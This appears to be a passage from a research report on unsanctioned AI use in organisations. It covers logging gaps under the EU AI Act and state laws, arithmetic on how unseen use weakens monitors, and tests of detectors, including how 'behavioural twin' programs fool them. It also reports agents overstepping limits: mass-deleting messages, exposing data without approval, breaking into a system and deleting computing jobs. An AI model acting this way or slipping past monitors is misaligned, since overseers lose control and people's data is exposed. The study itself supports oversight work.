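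Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that some xAI employees preferred Claude to Grok, xAI's own model, and used it for coding while the company was trying to sell Grok to businesses for the same purpose.

Anthropic had already revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. Anthropic's spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before GPT-5 launched. Crouse (2025) goes a little further in *Claude API Controversy*, writing that they used it to test GPT-5. OpenAI defended its access as normal for benchmarking and safety work, so it had evidently approved those uses. It is unclear whether OpenAI had also approved Claude Code for everyday programming.

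The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026) reports that Google bars most employees from tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex because of security concerns. One former employee said staff could ask for an exception if they had a business case. Three others said some Google DeepMind teams, including people working on the Gemini models, used Claude Code. The report does not establish whether they all had exceptions. The American Bazaar described an earlier email in which a Google vice president told software engineers to write code only with internal AI tools and to seek approval before using outside ones for other work. Google was also beginning to judge engineers partly on how well they used AI, which gave them a reason to want the best tool available.

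Amazon changed its position within months. In November 2025 it told engineers that it would keep supporting existing outside coding tools but did not plan to add more, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). By February 2026 teams needed formal approval to use Claude Code on code that runs live products. TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* reports that engineers complained the rules slowed them down, and notes that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Amazon later gave in and opened up access to both Claude and Codex, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*. An engineer who used Claude Code on a live product without approval would have broken the rules in February, but perhaps not a few months later.

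Meta allows Claude Code and Codex but limits what engineers may do with them. Internal guidelines seen by The Information cover the applied AI engineering division, which is building a replacement called MetaCode. Meta feared that output from the outside tools would get into its training data, so it told teams in one memo to pause some tasks. The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026) explains that by training on this output, Meta could accidentally distil a rival's model and breach the rival's terms. Engineers may not use AI output to create test tasks or analyse code, according to The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex*.

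A rule like Meta's is hard to enforce with the usual technical records. An engineer who fixes a bug with Claude Code and one who uses it to write a test task for MetaCode run the same approved program and connect to the same service, so the two uses differ only in the content of the exchange.

### Restrictions on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that can read email, manage a calendar, organise files and run commands on its user's computer. It became popular with software developers in early 2026, and several technology companies soon restricted it.

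*AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reports that in South Korea, the internet companies Naver and Kakao and the marketplace app Danggeun told employees in February that they could not use OpenClaw freely at work. A Kakao representative confirmed that the company had restricted it on the internal network and work devices "to protect the company's information assets". Naver and Danggeun reportedly blocked it as well.

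These companies were not rejecting outside AI in general. Anthropic says Naver has deployed Claude Code across its whole engineering organisation. Claude Code can also run commands on a laptop, so Naver probably objected less to agents themselves than to an agent it had not chosen and did not manage.

The evidence that Meta banned OpenClaw is weaker. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) lists Meta among the companies that banned it, but only in an AI-generated summary. The same entry mentions a flaw that allowed "log poisoning", in which an attacker plants text in a program's logs. This matters for oversight because an investigator might have little evidence besides the logs after an incident with an unapproved agent.

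Late that month Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on social media how OpenClaw had suddenly begun mass-deleting messages (recounted in Krebs on Security, 2026). This was not necessarily a breach of Meta's ban, since Yue may have been experimenting with a private account on a private computer. But it shows that expertise in AI safety offers little protection against an agent with broad permissions.

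An in-house agent can go wrong too. In *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, Mann describes how a Meta engineer used an internal tool similar to OpenClaw to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent acted without approval, which gave employees access to sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". The company's own tool was evidently no safer in this case, but the mistake triggered a security alert and led to an incident report. Meta might have had no alert or report if the engineer had run OpenClaw on a private laptop.

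| Company | Outside tool | Employer's position | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Claude through Cursor, until January 2026 | Tolerated, perhaps approved | A co-founder's message to staff |
| xAI | Claude through personal accounts and Blackbox AI, from January 2026 | Unclear | Unnamed people |
| OpenAI | Claude for benchmarking, 2025 | Approved | OpenAI's statement |
| OpenAI | Claude Code, 2025 | Unclear | Anthropic's statement |
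| Google | Claude Code and Codex | Forbidden for most staff, with exceptions | Former employees |
| Amazon | Claude Code | Approval needed for production code, later allowed | Internal guidance and press reports |
| Meta | Claude Code and Codex | Allowed within limits | Internal documents |
| Kakao | OpenClaw | Forbidden on the internal network and work devices | Kakao's statement |
| Naver and Danggeun | OpenClaw | Reportedly forbidden | Press report |
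| Meta | OpenClaw | Reportedly forbidden | AI-generated summary |

Much of this evidence comes from unnamed staff or from documents that only journalists have seen. The Decoder and The Next Web both took the Meta story from The Information, so their articles do not independently confirm it. Former employees of a company that is struggling to catch up may also describe it unkindly. The statements from Kakao, Anthropic and Wu are firmer evidence, although Anthropic was criticising a competitor. The reports establish that the practice exists at leading developers, but none shows how many engineers used an outside tool or how much code they wrote with it.

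### Who holds the logs

When an engineer asks Claude a question through Cursor, the question and usually some of the surrounding code go to outside companies, which can keep a record of the exchange. The engineer's employer gets a record only if its company account provides one or if it collects the history that coding agents leave on laptops. If the engineer uses a personal account, the employer can get a record only from the laptop. A reseller such as Blackbox AI adds another company to the chain, and Anthropic may then see the reseller's account rather than the engineer's.

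A developer may know less about its engineers' AI use than a competitor does. In 2025, Anthropic announced that OpenAI's staff had been using Claude Code. OpenAI could not have learned this by monitoring its own models.

The provider is a poor substitute for the developer's own monitor. Anthropic can search its records for breaches of its terms or dangerous requests, but it cannot easily tell which of xAI's files are sensitive, or whether a code change weakens a test that xAI relies on. Even if it noticed such a problem, it would have no obvious reason to tell xAI.

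The provider's records can also misidentify the program someone is using. VentureBeat reports that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, sent Anthropic's servers the identifying details of Claude Code. This let people run long automated jobs on a flat-rate subscription that Anthropic had priced for lighter use. Anthropic blocked the practice around the time it cut off xAI.

Code review still offers some protection, because a careful reviewer can spot a bad change whichever model wrote it. Training data are harder to check. If an engineer adds thousands of Claude's answers to a dataset, each answer may look good, but the new model will still pick up some of Claude's habits, including any faults the developer has never tested for.

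### Raters who ask a chatbot

AI developers also pay large numbers of people to write example answers and judge the answers their models give. In a common method, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use human ratings to check whether a finished model is accurate, polite or safe.

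Raters are supposed to provide a human check on the model. A rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice removes that check, while the developer's records still show a human judgement. If the chatbot runs on the model in training, or on a closely related one, the model is partly grading itself. It may then learn to repeat mistakes it cannot detect.

Developers sometimes use AI to grade AI on purpose, which is a different matter. They choose the grader, keep its output and can compare it with human judgements. Unsanctioned use by raters spoils that comparison. Suppose that careful people agree with an AI grader in a share h of cases, and that raters secretly copy the same grader's verdict in a share s of cases. The developer will then measure:

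apparent agreement = s + (1 − s) × h

If raters independently agree with the AI grader 70 per cent of the time but copy 40 per cent of their verdicts from it, the apparent agreement is 82 per cent. The developer might conclude that the grader is good enough to replace most of the raters, on evidence that partly came from the grader. These numbers are invented, but copying always inflates the apparent agreement. Comparing raters with one another would not reliably expose the problem, since two people who copy the same chatbot will usually agree.

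Meta was trying to avoid accidental distillation, but it could still happen through the people who write its training data. If a specialist whom Meta pays to write programming exercises has Claude write them, Claude's output enters Meta's training data even if every Meta engineer has followed the rules.

The best-known measurement of language model use by paid online workers dates from 2023 and is now of historical interest. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues hired 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise extracts from medical research papers. The researchers recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted in text, and trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's. Using both methods, they estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model.

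That range corresponds to between 15 and 20 people. With a sample of 44, chance could shift an estimate of 40 per cent by about 14 points in either direction. ChatGPT also summarises quickly and well, so the workers were unusually tempted to use it. The study is good evidence that the practice was already common in one kind of crowd work within months of ChatGPT's release, but it does not measure the rate among the raters whom AI developers employ today. A later experiment by some of the same researchers tested ways to prevent the practice.

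No good current estimate of that rate exists, and it could be higher or lower than in 2023. Chatbots are much better now and far more people use them, which could raise the rate. But much of the work has moved from simple summaries to specialised questions, for which developers recruit people with relevant expertise and have more reason to check the results. Experts may also take more pride in their answers, although those paid by the task save just as much time by copying from a chatbot.

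The methods from 2023 could not establish whether raters use outside models, even in a larger study, because they rely on keystrokes and written text. A rater who chooses between two answers may produce only a click, which looks the same whether the rater or a model made the choice. The developer's own logs don't help much either. Anthropic, for example, had kept workers' exchanges with its models on its contractor platforms, but such a record would not include a question that a worker put to another chatbot.

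## What unseen use does to logs, monitoring and control

Missing logs do the most damage when people assume the logs are complete. Regulators come close to assuming this when they require organisations to keep records of AI use or report on its risks. So do safety teams when they treat few alerts from a monitor as evidence that little is going wrong.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires "deployers" of high-risk AI systems to keep logs. Deployers are organisations that use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes, and high-risk systems include those for employment decisions, education, credit and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep the logs that such a system generates for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must also monitor how the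 system operates, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and appoint competent people to oversee it.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU delayed them because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. The amendment did not change the wording of the logging duty.

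A recruiter might paste fifty CVs into a free chatbot through a personal account and ask for the five best candidates. Whether the chatbot is a high-risk system depends on what its provider intends it for. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. If the provider properly excludes recruitment, an organisation that still uses the chatbot for it may have changed the system's purpose and could take on the much heavier duties of a provider. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act.

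It is also uncertain whether the recruiter's employer is a deployer at all. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #22* (2025) argues that an employer which merely tolerates free browser tools may lack the necessary authority over them, whereas one whose operations depend on the tools probably has it. TechRadar's *Shadow AI is a security problem*, by contrast, says employers have a deployer's duties "regardless of whether those systems were formally sanctioned", and gives the screening of CVs as an example. That claim is too confident, because the definition of a deployer depends on authority over the tool. An employer that banned the chatbot and enforced the ban has a better defence than one that knew about its use and benefited from faster hiring.

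The employer probably ends up without a log whether or not it is a deployer. A non-deployer has no duty to keep one, and a deployer's duty may not cover a conversation in the recruiter's personal account, which is arguably outside the employer's control. The Act's other duties for deployers have no such exception. An employer that does not know about the chatbot cannot appoint anyone to oversee it, suspend it or tell applicants that AI helped to assess them, so it could unknowingly break several of these duties while complying with the logging rule.

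Approving an AI tool does not guarantee a usable log either. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that most medium-sized companies have record-retention policies but often cannot show that these cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The amended Act also lets the EU's AI Office order some companies to retain data it needs to assess compliance, but such an order cannot recover conversations the company never had a record of.

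Australia's critical infrastructure law requires operators to register their assets and report cyber incidents. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues point out that such rules assume operators can identify their systems, draw a boundary around them and observe what they do. Unsanctioned AI use undermines all three assumptions, so an operator may appear compliant without having the records to prove it.

### California and New York

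Two American state laws deal specifically with AI developers' internal use. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). Both laws cover developers of "frontier" models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

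*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires these large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains nearly identical provisions. None of the provisions on internal use mentions logs, so a developer can choose how to find out what its staff are doing.

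The provisions apply only to a developer's use of "its frontier models". If a Google engineer writes code with Anthropic's Claude, Google is not using its own model, and the engineer is Anthropic's customer. A developer's staff can therefore use a rival's model on its code without that use appearing in either company's summary of internal use. The provisions also exclude small open models run on a laptop if they were trained with less computing power than the threshold.

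Access by paid raters is a less obvious gap. Both laws exclude from "deployment" any access that a developer gives outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so the contractor platforms on which Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off would probably not count as deployment. Whether they count as internal use is arguable, because neither law defines the term.

| Law | Applies from | Records or summaries | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
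|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Logs under the deployer's control, for at least six months | Immediately after the deployer identifies it |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Summary of internal-use risk assessments, usually every three months | 15 days after the developer discovers it |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours after the developer determines that it happened, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so |

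All three deadlines start when somebody at the organisation learns of the incident. New York's wording is the stricter of the two state laws because a developer cannot gain time by putting off a conclusion that the facts already support, but this does not help when nobody has the facts. Anthropic took about seven months to notice that one of its models had broken into a real system in January 2026. The break-in probably did not meet the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident, most of which requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. If it had, California's 15-day deadline would have started only in August. A developer that searches its records less thoroughly will report fewer incidents, and report them later, without missing a deadline.

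Both state laws also forbid materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that wrongly claims to monitor all internal use could rely on this exemption, but its defence would be much weaker if it had never looked for use outside its logs.

### How much a monitor catches

A developer may monitor 99.9 per cent of the traffic it knows about, as OpenAI reported for its internal coding, and still miss a good deal. The share of problems that a monitor catches depends on:

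- u, the share of all AI use that the organisation does not know about
- c, the share of known use that the monitor sees
- d, the share of problems that the monitor recognises in what it sees

If problems are equally common in known and unknown use, then:

share caught = (1 − u) × c × d

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organisation doesn't know about 5 per cent of its AI use, and that its monitoring covers 99.9 per cent of the rest and detects 80 per cent of the problems in what it covers. The monitoring then catches 0.95 × 0.999 × 0.80, or 75.9 per cent, of all problems. If the organisation knew about all use, the monitoring would catch only about four percentage points more.

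The result is much worse if unknown use is also riskier. If problems are r times as common there, the formula becomes:

share caught = c × d × (1 − u) ÷ (1 − u + r × u)

If problems are five times as common in unknown use, the 5 per cent of use that is unknown contains 21 per cent of all problems, and the monitor catches 63.3 per cent of the total. The table shows the share that the same monitor catches for other combinations.

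| Unknown share of all use | Problems half as common there | Equally common | Five times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.5% | 79.1% | 76.1% |
| 5% | 77.9% | 75.9% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 71.0% | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| 50% | 53.3% | 40.0% | 13.3% |

The organisation would report 99.9 per cent coverage and 80 per cent detection in each of these cases, because it measures both only on the use it knows about.

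Which improvement would catch the most problems also depends on how risky the unknown use is. Covering the last 0.1 per cent of known traffic would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. If 5 per cent of use is unknown and problems are equally common everywhere, raising the monitor's detection rate from 80 to 90 per cent would lift the share of problems caught to 85.4 per cent. Finding all the unknown use and monitoring it equally well would lift it only to 79.9 per cent. If problems are five times as common in unknown use, finding that use would still bring the share to 79.9 per cent, but the better monitor would catch only 71.2 per cent. The two options are equally good when problems are about 2.4 times as common in unknown use.

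### Why unknown use differs from the rest

People usually have a reason for avoiding the approved route, and that reason often affects the risk. The approved tool may refuse the task or lack the permissions the job needs, or the rules may forbid putting the data into it. One infrastructure manager interviewed by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues suspected that staff working from home or out on site were using AI on personal devices. Other managers mentioned administrators, who can change far more systems than an ordinary office worker, so an agent with their permissions can do more harm. The agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs at Anthropic was unlogged and running on a particularly sensitive cluster.

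But a lot of unseen use is trivial. Someone who asks a chatbot on their phone to make an email more polite is unlikely to harm anyone, and the chatbot cannot delete a company folder. Unseen use may therefore be safer than known use for some kinds of harm and more dangerous for others, so an organisation using the formula should estimate r separately for leaks of confidential data, faulty work and damage by agents.

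Monitoring can change which AI use remains visible. For example, staff might hold 1,000 logged AI conversations a week, 20 of which involve forbidden data. If the employer announced that it would start reading the logs, and staff moved ten of those 20 conversations to private phones, the share of logged conversations involving forbidden data would fall from 2 per cent to about 1 per cent. A manager who saw only the logs would conclude that the announcement had worked, although staff were sharing as much forbidden data as before.

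Reading more logs cannot correct this error, because the missing conversations are not in them. An organisation can roughly estimate how many AI tools it is missing by comparing two separate searches, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose web records show 60 AI tools, a staff survey shows 50, and 30 appear in both. The survey found half of the tools in the web records, so it probably found about half of all the tools in use. That suggests a total of about 100 tools, of which the two searches together found 80.

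This estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same tools. For example, a local model on an administrator's laptop generates no web traffic, and the administrator may not mention it in a survey. The method also counts tools rather than conversations, so it does not directly give the u in the formula.

### What 10,000 clean sessions prove

A safety team that reviews 10,000 logged sessions and finds no problems may ask how common problems could still be. If each session independently has a chance p of going wrong, the chance of seeing no problem in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 sessions, this chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.03 per cent, so the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about three in 10,000 sessions go wrong. In general, this upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n.

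The calculation assumes that reviewers would recognise every problem. If they recognise only 80 per cent, the limit rises to nearly 0.04 per cent. It also assumes that the sessions are independent. The team learns less from a thousand sessions by one careful user than from one session each by a thousand users.

Even under perfect conditions, the limit applies only to the kind of session that the organisation logs. If another 5 per cent of sessions are unknown, the evidence from the logs allows an overall rate as high as:

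0.95 × 0.03% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5%

The team cannot use the logs to rule out that every unseen session went wrong, though nobody would seriously expect that. Reviewing a million clean sessions instead of 10,000 would not help, because almost all of the 5 per cent limit comes from the unseen sessions. If the team assumes that problems are at most five times as common in unseen sessions as in logged ones, the overall limit drops to about 0.04 per cent. That lower figure depends almost entirely on the assumption, so the team should state it and give reasons for it.

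Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when its first search for break-ins missed a separate batch of transcripts. That batch contained a record of a break-in that a more careful search of the other transcripts would not have revealed.

### Controls that need an inventory

Security teams often attach access limits to a particular tool. For example, an approved agent may need approval before it runs a command and may be unable to reach the systems that serve customers. An unlisted agent on the same laptop has none of these limits and can usually do whatever its user can. Limits on the data or the account, such as the New South Wales agency's restrictions on downloads, are more reliable. They also depend on an inventory, but an organisation can list its databases and accounts more easily than its staff's AI tools.

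To stop using a model, an organisation can disable company accounts, withdraw keys or block a web address. It may have to act quickly if the provider reports a serious flaw, and Article 26 will require deployers to suspend a high-risk system when they have reason to think it presents a risk. Workers with personal accounts could keep using the model, and the employer would have no list of people to warn. A scheduled script that uses a worker's own key, perhaps to draft part of a weekly report, would also keep running until someone found it or the key stopped working. Managers could therefore wrongly believe that the organisation had stopped using the model.

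After an incident, responders need to know who used the tool, which data it received and where its output went. Without a log, they must either guess or assume the worst, which can mean a great deal of work over a harmless incident. If an unlogged agent ran under an account that could read twenty databases, the cautious response is to treat all twenty as exposed and change every password the agent could have reached, even though a log might have shown that it opened only one.

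Unseen use also weakens safety arguments, in which a developer or operator explains why a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Many of these arguments rely on several safeguards, each of which stops some of what the others miss. Suppose a monitor misses 20 per cent of harmful actions, a permission check misses 10 per cent and code review misses 30 per cent. If the safeguards fail independently, the share that gets past all three is:

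0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6%

Now suppose that 5 per cent of harmful actions come from unlisted agents, which face only the code review. The share that gets through becomes:

0.95 × 0.6% + 0.05 × 30% ≈ 2.1%

The failure rate has more than tripled, and unlisted agents cause over 70 per cent of the failures. Even a perfect monitor would reduce the rate only to 1.5 per cent, because it would not cover those agents' actions. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. As an organisation adds safeguards for the tools it knows about, tools it doesn't know about will cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

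An organisation can account for unlisted AI tools in its safety argument in two ways. It can limit the argument to listed tools and state that limit, which is honest but leaves the rest of the risk unassessed. Or it can estimate unlisted use and show that the overall risk is acceptable even if that use is several times as dangerous as the use of listed tools. The second approach is more useful, but few organisations have the evidence it requires.

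### How unapproved tools could multiply

The arithmetic so far treats the unknown share as fixed. Canale and Soulis designed their growth model to show how it might increase once agents start to create tools of their own. They begin with ordinary shadow IT, in which people adopt unapproved tools that somebody else made:

S(t+1) = (1 − δ) · S(t) + κ · A(t)

S is the number of unapproved tools in month t, A is the number of people who adopt such tools, κ is the number each adopter acquires per month, and δ is the share of those tools that disappears each month. Once all N people in an organisation are adopters, S settles at κN ÷ δ, where as many tools disappear each month as are acquired.

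Agents change the equation in two ways:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(t) + ρ · A(t)

| Term | Meaning | Value in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| X | Stock of unapproved scripts, automations, servers and similar artefacts | The result |
| A | Employees who use an unapproved agent | Half the workforce after seven months, eventually almost everyone |
| ρ | Artefacts that each of these employees creates per month | 0.5 |
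| δ | Share of the stock that people retire or abandon per month | 0.05, later 0.15 |
| σφ | New artefacts per existing artefact per month, created without a person | 0.10, implied by the other figures |

The creation rate ρ replaces κ and is probably much higher, because an employee with an agent can build a small tool in minutes. Ordinary shadow IT has no equivalent of the self-reproduction term, which multiplies the agentic share φ by the monthly output σ of each agentic artefact.

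The outcome depends on whether σφ is larger than δ. With retirement at 5 per cent a month and self-reproduction at 10 per cent, the existing stock grows by 5 per cent a month. It would double in about 14 months even if employees stopped creating anything. With retirement at 15 per cent, the stock shrinks by 5 per cent a month apart from new additions, and settles at:

ρ ÷ (δ − σφ) = 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 artefacts per employee

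The final level changes sharply with δ near the threshold. It would be 50 artefacts per employee with retirement at 11 per cent, and five at 20 per cent. An organisation that only just avoids exponential growth would therefore still have many unapproved tools, and somebody may have to find and assess each one.

According to Canale and Soulis, approved alternatives can reduce A, tighter permissions can reduce ρ and σ, and a policy on automations can reduce φ. Detection alone changes none of these terms, but an organisation has to find an artefact before it can deliberately retire it.

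This makes the average retirement rate misleading. Suppose an organisation can see only a third of its artefacts, in line with the vendor estimate of how much AI use security teams know about. Removing an extra 30 per cent of the visible artefacts every month would raise the average retirement rate from 5 to 15 per cent, but the hidden two-thirds would still disappear at only 5 per cent a month. If the hidden artefacts reproduce at 10 per cent a month and their offspring stay hidden too, the hidden stock will grow exponentially, however many visible artefacts the organisation removes.

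### Why the model is not a forecast

The growth model is linear, so growth is exponential once σφ exceeds δ. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a real organisation would run into limits, such as computing budgets, employees' attention and the number of tasks worth automating. They do not claim that any organisation is above the threshold today.

Nobody appears to have measured σ. The available data show only that agents increasingly act, not that the artefacts they leave behind go on to create others. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, grew from 27 to 65 per cent of tool use under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in little more than a year. The wider trends the paper cites come partly from vendors and from the analyst firm Gartner, whose forecasts mostly concern approved business software. Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40 per cent of agentic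 AI projects by the end of 2027.

Another weakness of the model is that it keeps φ constant. An automation might use a model to write ten reporting scripts a month, none of which calls a model. The scripts would add to the stock of artefacts but could not create more, so the agentic share would fall and growth would slow. Exponential growth without human help requires agentic artefacts to create other agentic artefacts faster than they disappear. They probably create ordinary scripts much more often than new agents, so such growth is less likely than the equation implies.

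An organisation could test this on a small scale by taking a few hundred known agentic artefacts, recording everything they create without a person's instruction over several months, and counting how many of those creations are themselves agentic. The count would be more informative than any of the illustrative values, but it would describe only the artefacts the organisation had already found.

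## Tests of methods for detecting unapproved AI

An organisation can look for unapproved AI on its network, on its laptops, in its accounts or in the work staff hand in. Each method misses some kinds of use. Researchers have measured the accuracy of only some of these methods, mostly under laboratory conditions.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Web proxy with a catalogue of apps | Visits to listed AI services | Unlisted services, private phones, local models |
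| Analysis of encrypted traffic | Which model or agent probably produced the traffic | Local models, and the program and person responsible |
| Software inventory | Installed AI products | Scripts without an installer, chats in a browser |
| Endpoint scan | AI programs that are running, installed or recently used | Very brief activity, private devices |
| DLP | Sensitive data on its way to an AI service | Use that involves no data it recognises as sensitive |
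| Account controls | Use of company accounts, and outside tools with access to them | Personal accounts |
| Signs in the finished work | AI-written text, whatever device the worker used | Which tool wrote it, and use that leaves no sign |

### Catalogues, DLP and account controls

Microsoft's catalogue now lists over 35,000 cloud applications, including AI model providers and MCP servers. Employers can add missing applications by hand, according to Microsoft, but only if they know the applications exist.

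New chatbots and aggregators appear faster than people can list them. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Kassa, Bonacci and Wang (2026) therefore tried to automate the work for universities that want to block chatbots during exams. They gave three small language models the address, description and content of 126 websites, half of which offered an AI chatbot. The best model had an F1 score of 0.84, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of AI sites the model found with the share of its flags that were right. Most of the errors were AI sites that went unflagged. Some sites detected the researchers' crawler, and the models misjudged some aggregators. Larger models would probably judge aggregators better, but they would have the same trouble with sites that block crawlers.

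Kassa and colleagues also blocked all 63 AI sites on a test network without affecting the other 63 sites. This shows only that blocking works for addresses already on the list.

DLP software similarly depends on the route the data take. Microsoft advises employers to set up DLP rules in its Edge browser and block other browsers, because staff could otherwise reach unmanaged AI apps through an unprotected browser. There appear to be no public tests of how much sensitive text such rules catch on its way to a chatbot.

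Account controls do not require guessing what a program is doing, but they cover only the accounts the employer manages. An employer can also check its own mail and file systems for outside tools. ChatGPT, for example, can connect to Outlook, SharePoint and Teams, and Microsoft lets security teams see the permissions that such AI apps hold. A similar check might have alerted Vercel to the outside AI tool that hackers used to take over an employee's account.

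### Patterns in encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words that pass between a worker and a model, but not the size and timing of the data packets. Models generate text at different speeds and send it in chunks of different sizes, which gives each a recognisable pattern. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models and trained a classifier that identified the model with 97.7 per cent accuracy.

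An employer could not expect anything like this accuracy. The classifier only had to choose among ten models it had already learned, all fairly small and run on the researchers' own server. When the researchers reworded the prompts, accuracy fell from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent. More importantly, an employer first needs to know whether a connection involves AI at all. The test included only exchanges with AI models, so it does not show how often the classifier would mistake a video call or a file download for a chatbot.

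Conditions in a real office are also messier than in a test. *MINT* (2026), a study of AI network traffic, found that a program calling a model directly used a single connection with clearly separate stages, while the same prompt in a browser produced several connections at once. A classifier trained on traffic from direct calls may do badly on browser traffic.

Agents leave more distinctive traffic patterns than chatbots because they search, call tools and wait for results. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) identified 50 agents from their encrypted traffic with an F1 score of 0.87. The typical score stayed above 0.80 when they added agents that the classifier had not been trained on.

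Zhang and colleagues then used the same technique to infer people's occupations from the agents they used. In a test with 49 volunteers, the classifier's top three guesses from 12 occupational groups included the right one 69 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guesses. An employer already knows its staff's occupations, but they warn that repeated use of a diagnostic agent could similarly reveal an illness. Traffic analysis would therefore give an employer private information it should not have, without establishing for certain which program on the laptop produced the traffic.

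### Behavioural twins

Security software often deals with programs that aren't in any inventory by watching what they do. An AI agent stays connected to an outside service and runs commands on the laptop, but a lot of ordinary software does too, so this pattern alone doesn't identify an agent. For example, developers constantly use the command npm install, which downloads code packages over an encrypted connection and runs their installation scripts.

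Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they do the same things but contact different services. For example, an agent might contact a model every five seconds and pass commands to a shell, the program that carries out typed instructions. If its author replaces the model with a public index of software packages, it becomes a normal automation script with the same processes, connections and timing.

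Write B(p) for everything that a detector can observe about the behaviour of program p, leaving out the names of the program and of the service it contacts. If a detector f uses only B, then for any twins a and b:

if B(a) = B(b), then f(B(a)) = f(B(b))

If an agent and a harmless script behave identically under the detector's rules, the detector must either flag both or miss both. More sensitive behavioural rules might still separate agents from scripts in practice, perhaps by the timing of a model's streamed answer. Canale and Soulis did not test such rules. Their solution was to also check the service's name or address.

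### The endpoint test

The Agent Detector program looks for software that is connected to a known AI service and has opened a shell. It also uses evidence from installed products, settings and recent activity, but does not read prompts or documents. Its catalogue contains 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services.

In November 2026 they tested it on one Windows workstation with 24 programs or tasks:

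- Twelve were synthetic agents. Most of them stayed connected to a real AI service and sent a harmless command to a shell every few seconds. They used invalid keys, so no model ever answered.
- Three were AI components that were not agents: a program that loaded a module for running models, an MCP server, and a script that contacted a model but had no tools.
- Nine were harmless workloads: three behavioural twins, five common developer tasks, and a script that had inherited a setting for an AI service without ever contacting one.

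Each had eight seconds to settle and then ran for another 24 seconds, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. For comparison, Canale and Soulis used one detector that recognised only program names and two rules based only on behaviour. The narrower rule flagged interpreters, such as Python, that had an encrypted connection and had opened a shell. The broader rule flagged any program that had done both. The comparison detectors checked about once a second, which gave them an advantage in catching brief activity.

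The two authors repeated the whole test five times with an ordinary user's rights. The table counts a program if the detector flagged it in most of those runs.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | AI components found, of 3 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program names only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of interpreters | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

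Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. The broader rule also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer, which were running on the workstation. Both rules missed an agent that used a local model and another that controlled a browser instead of a shell.

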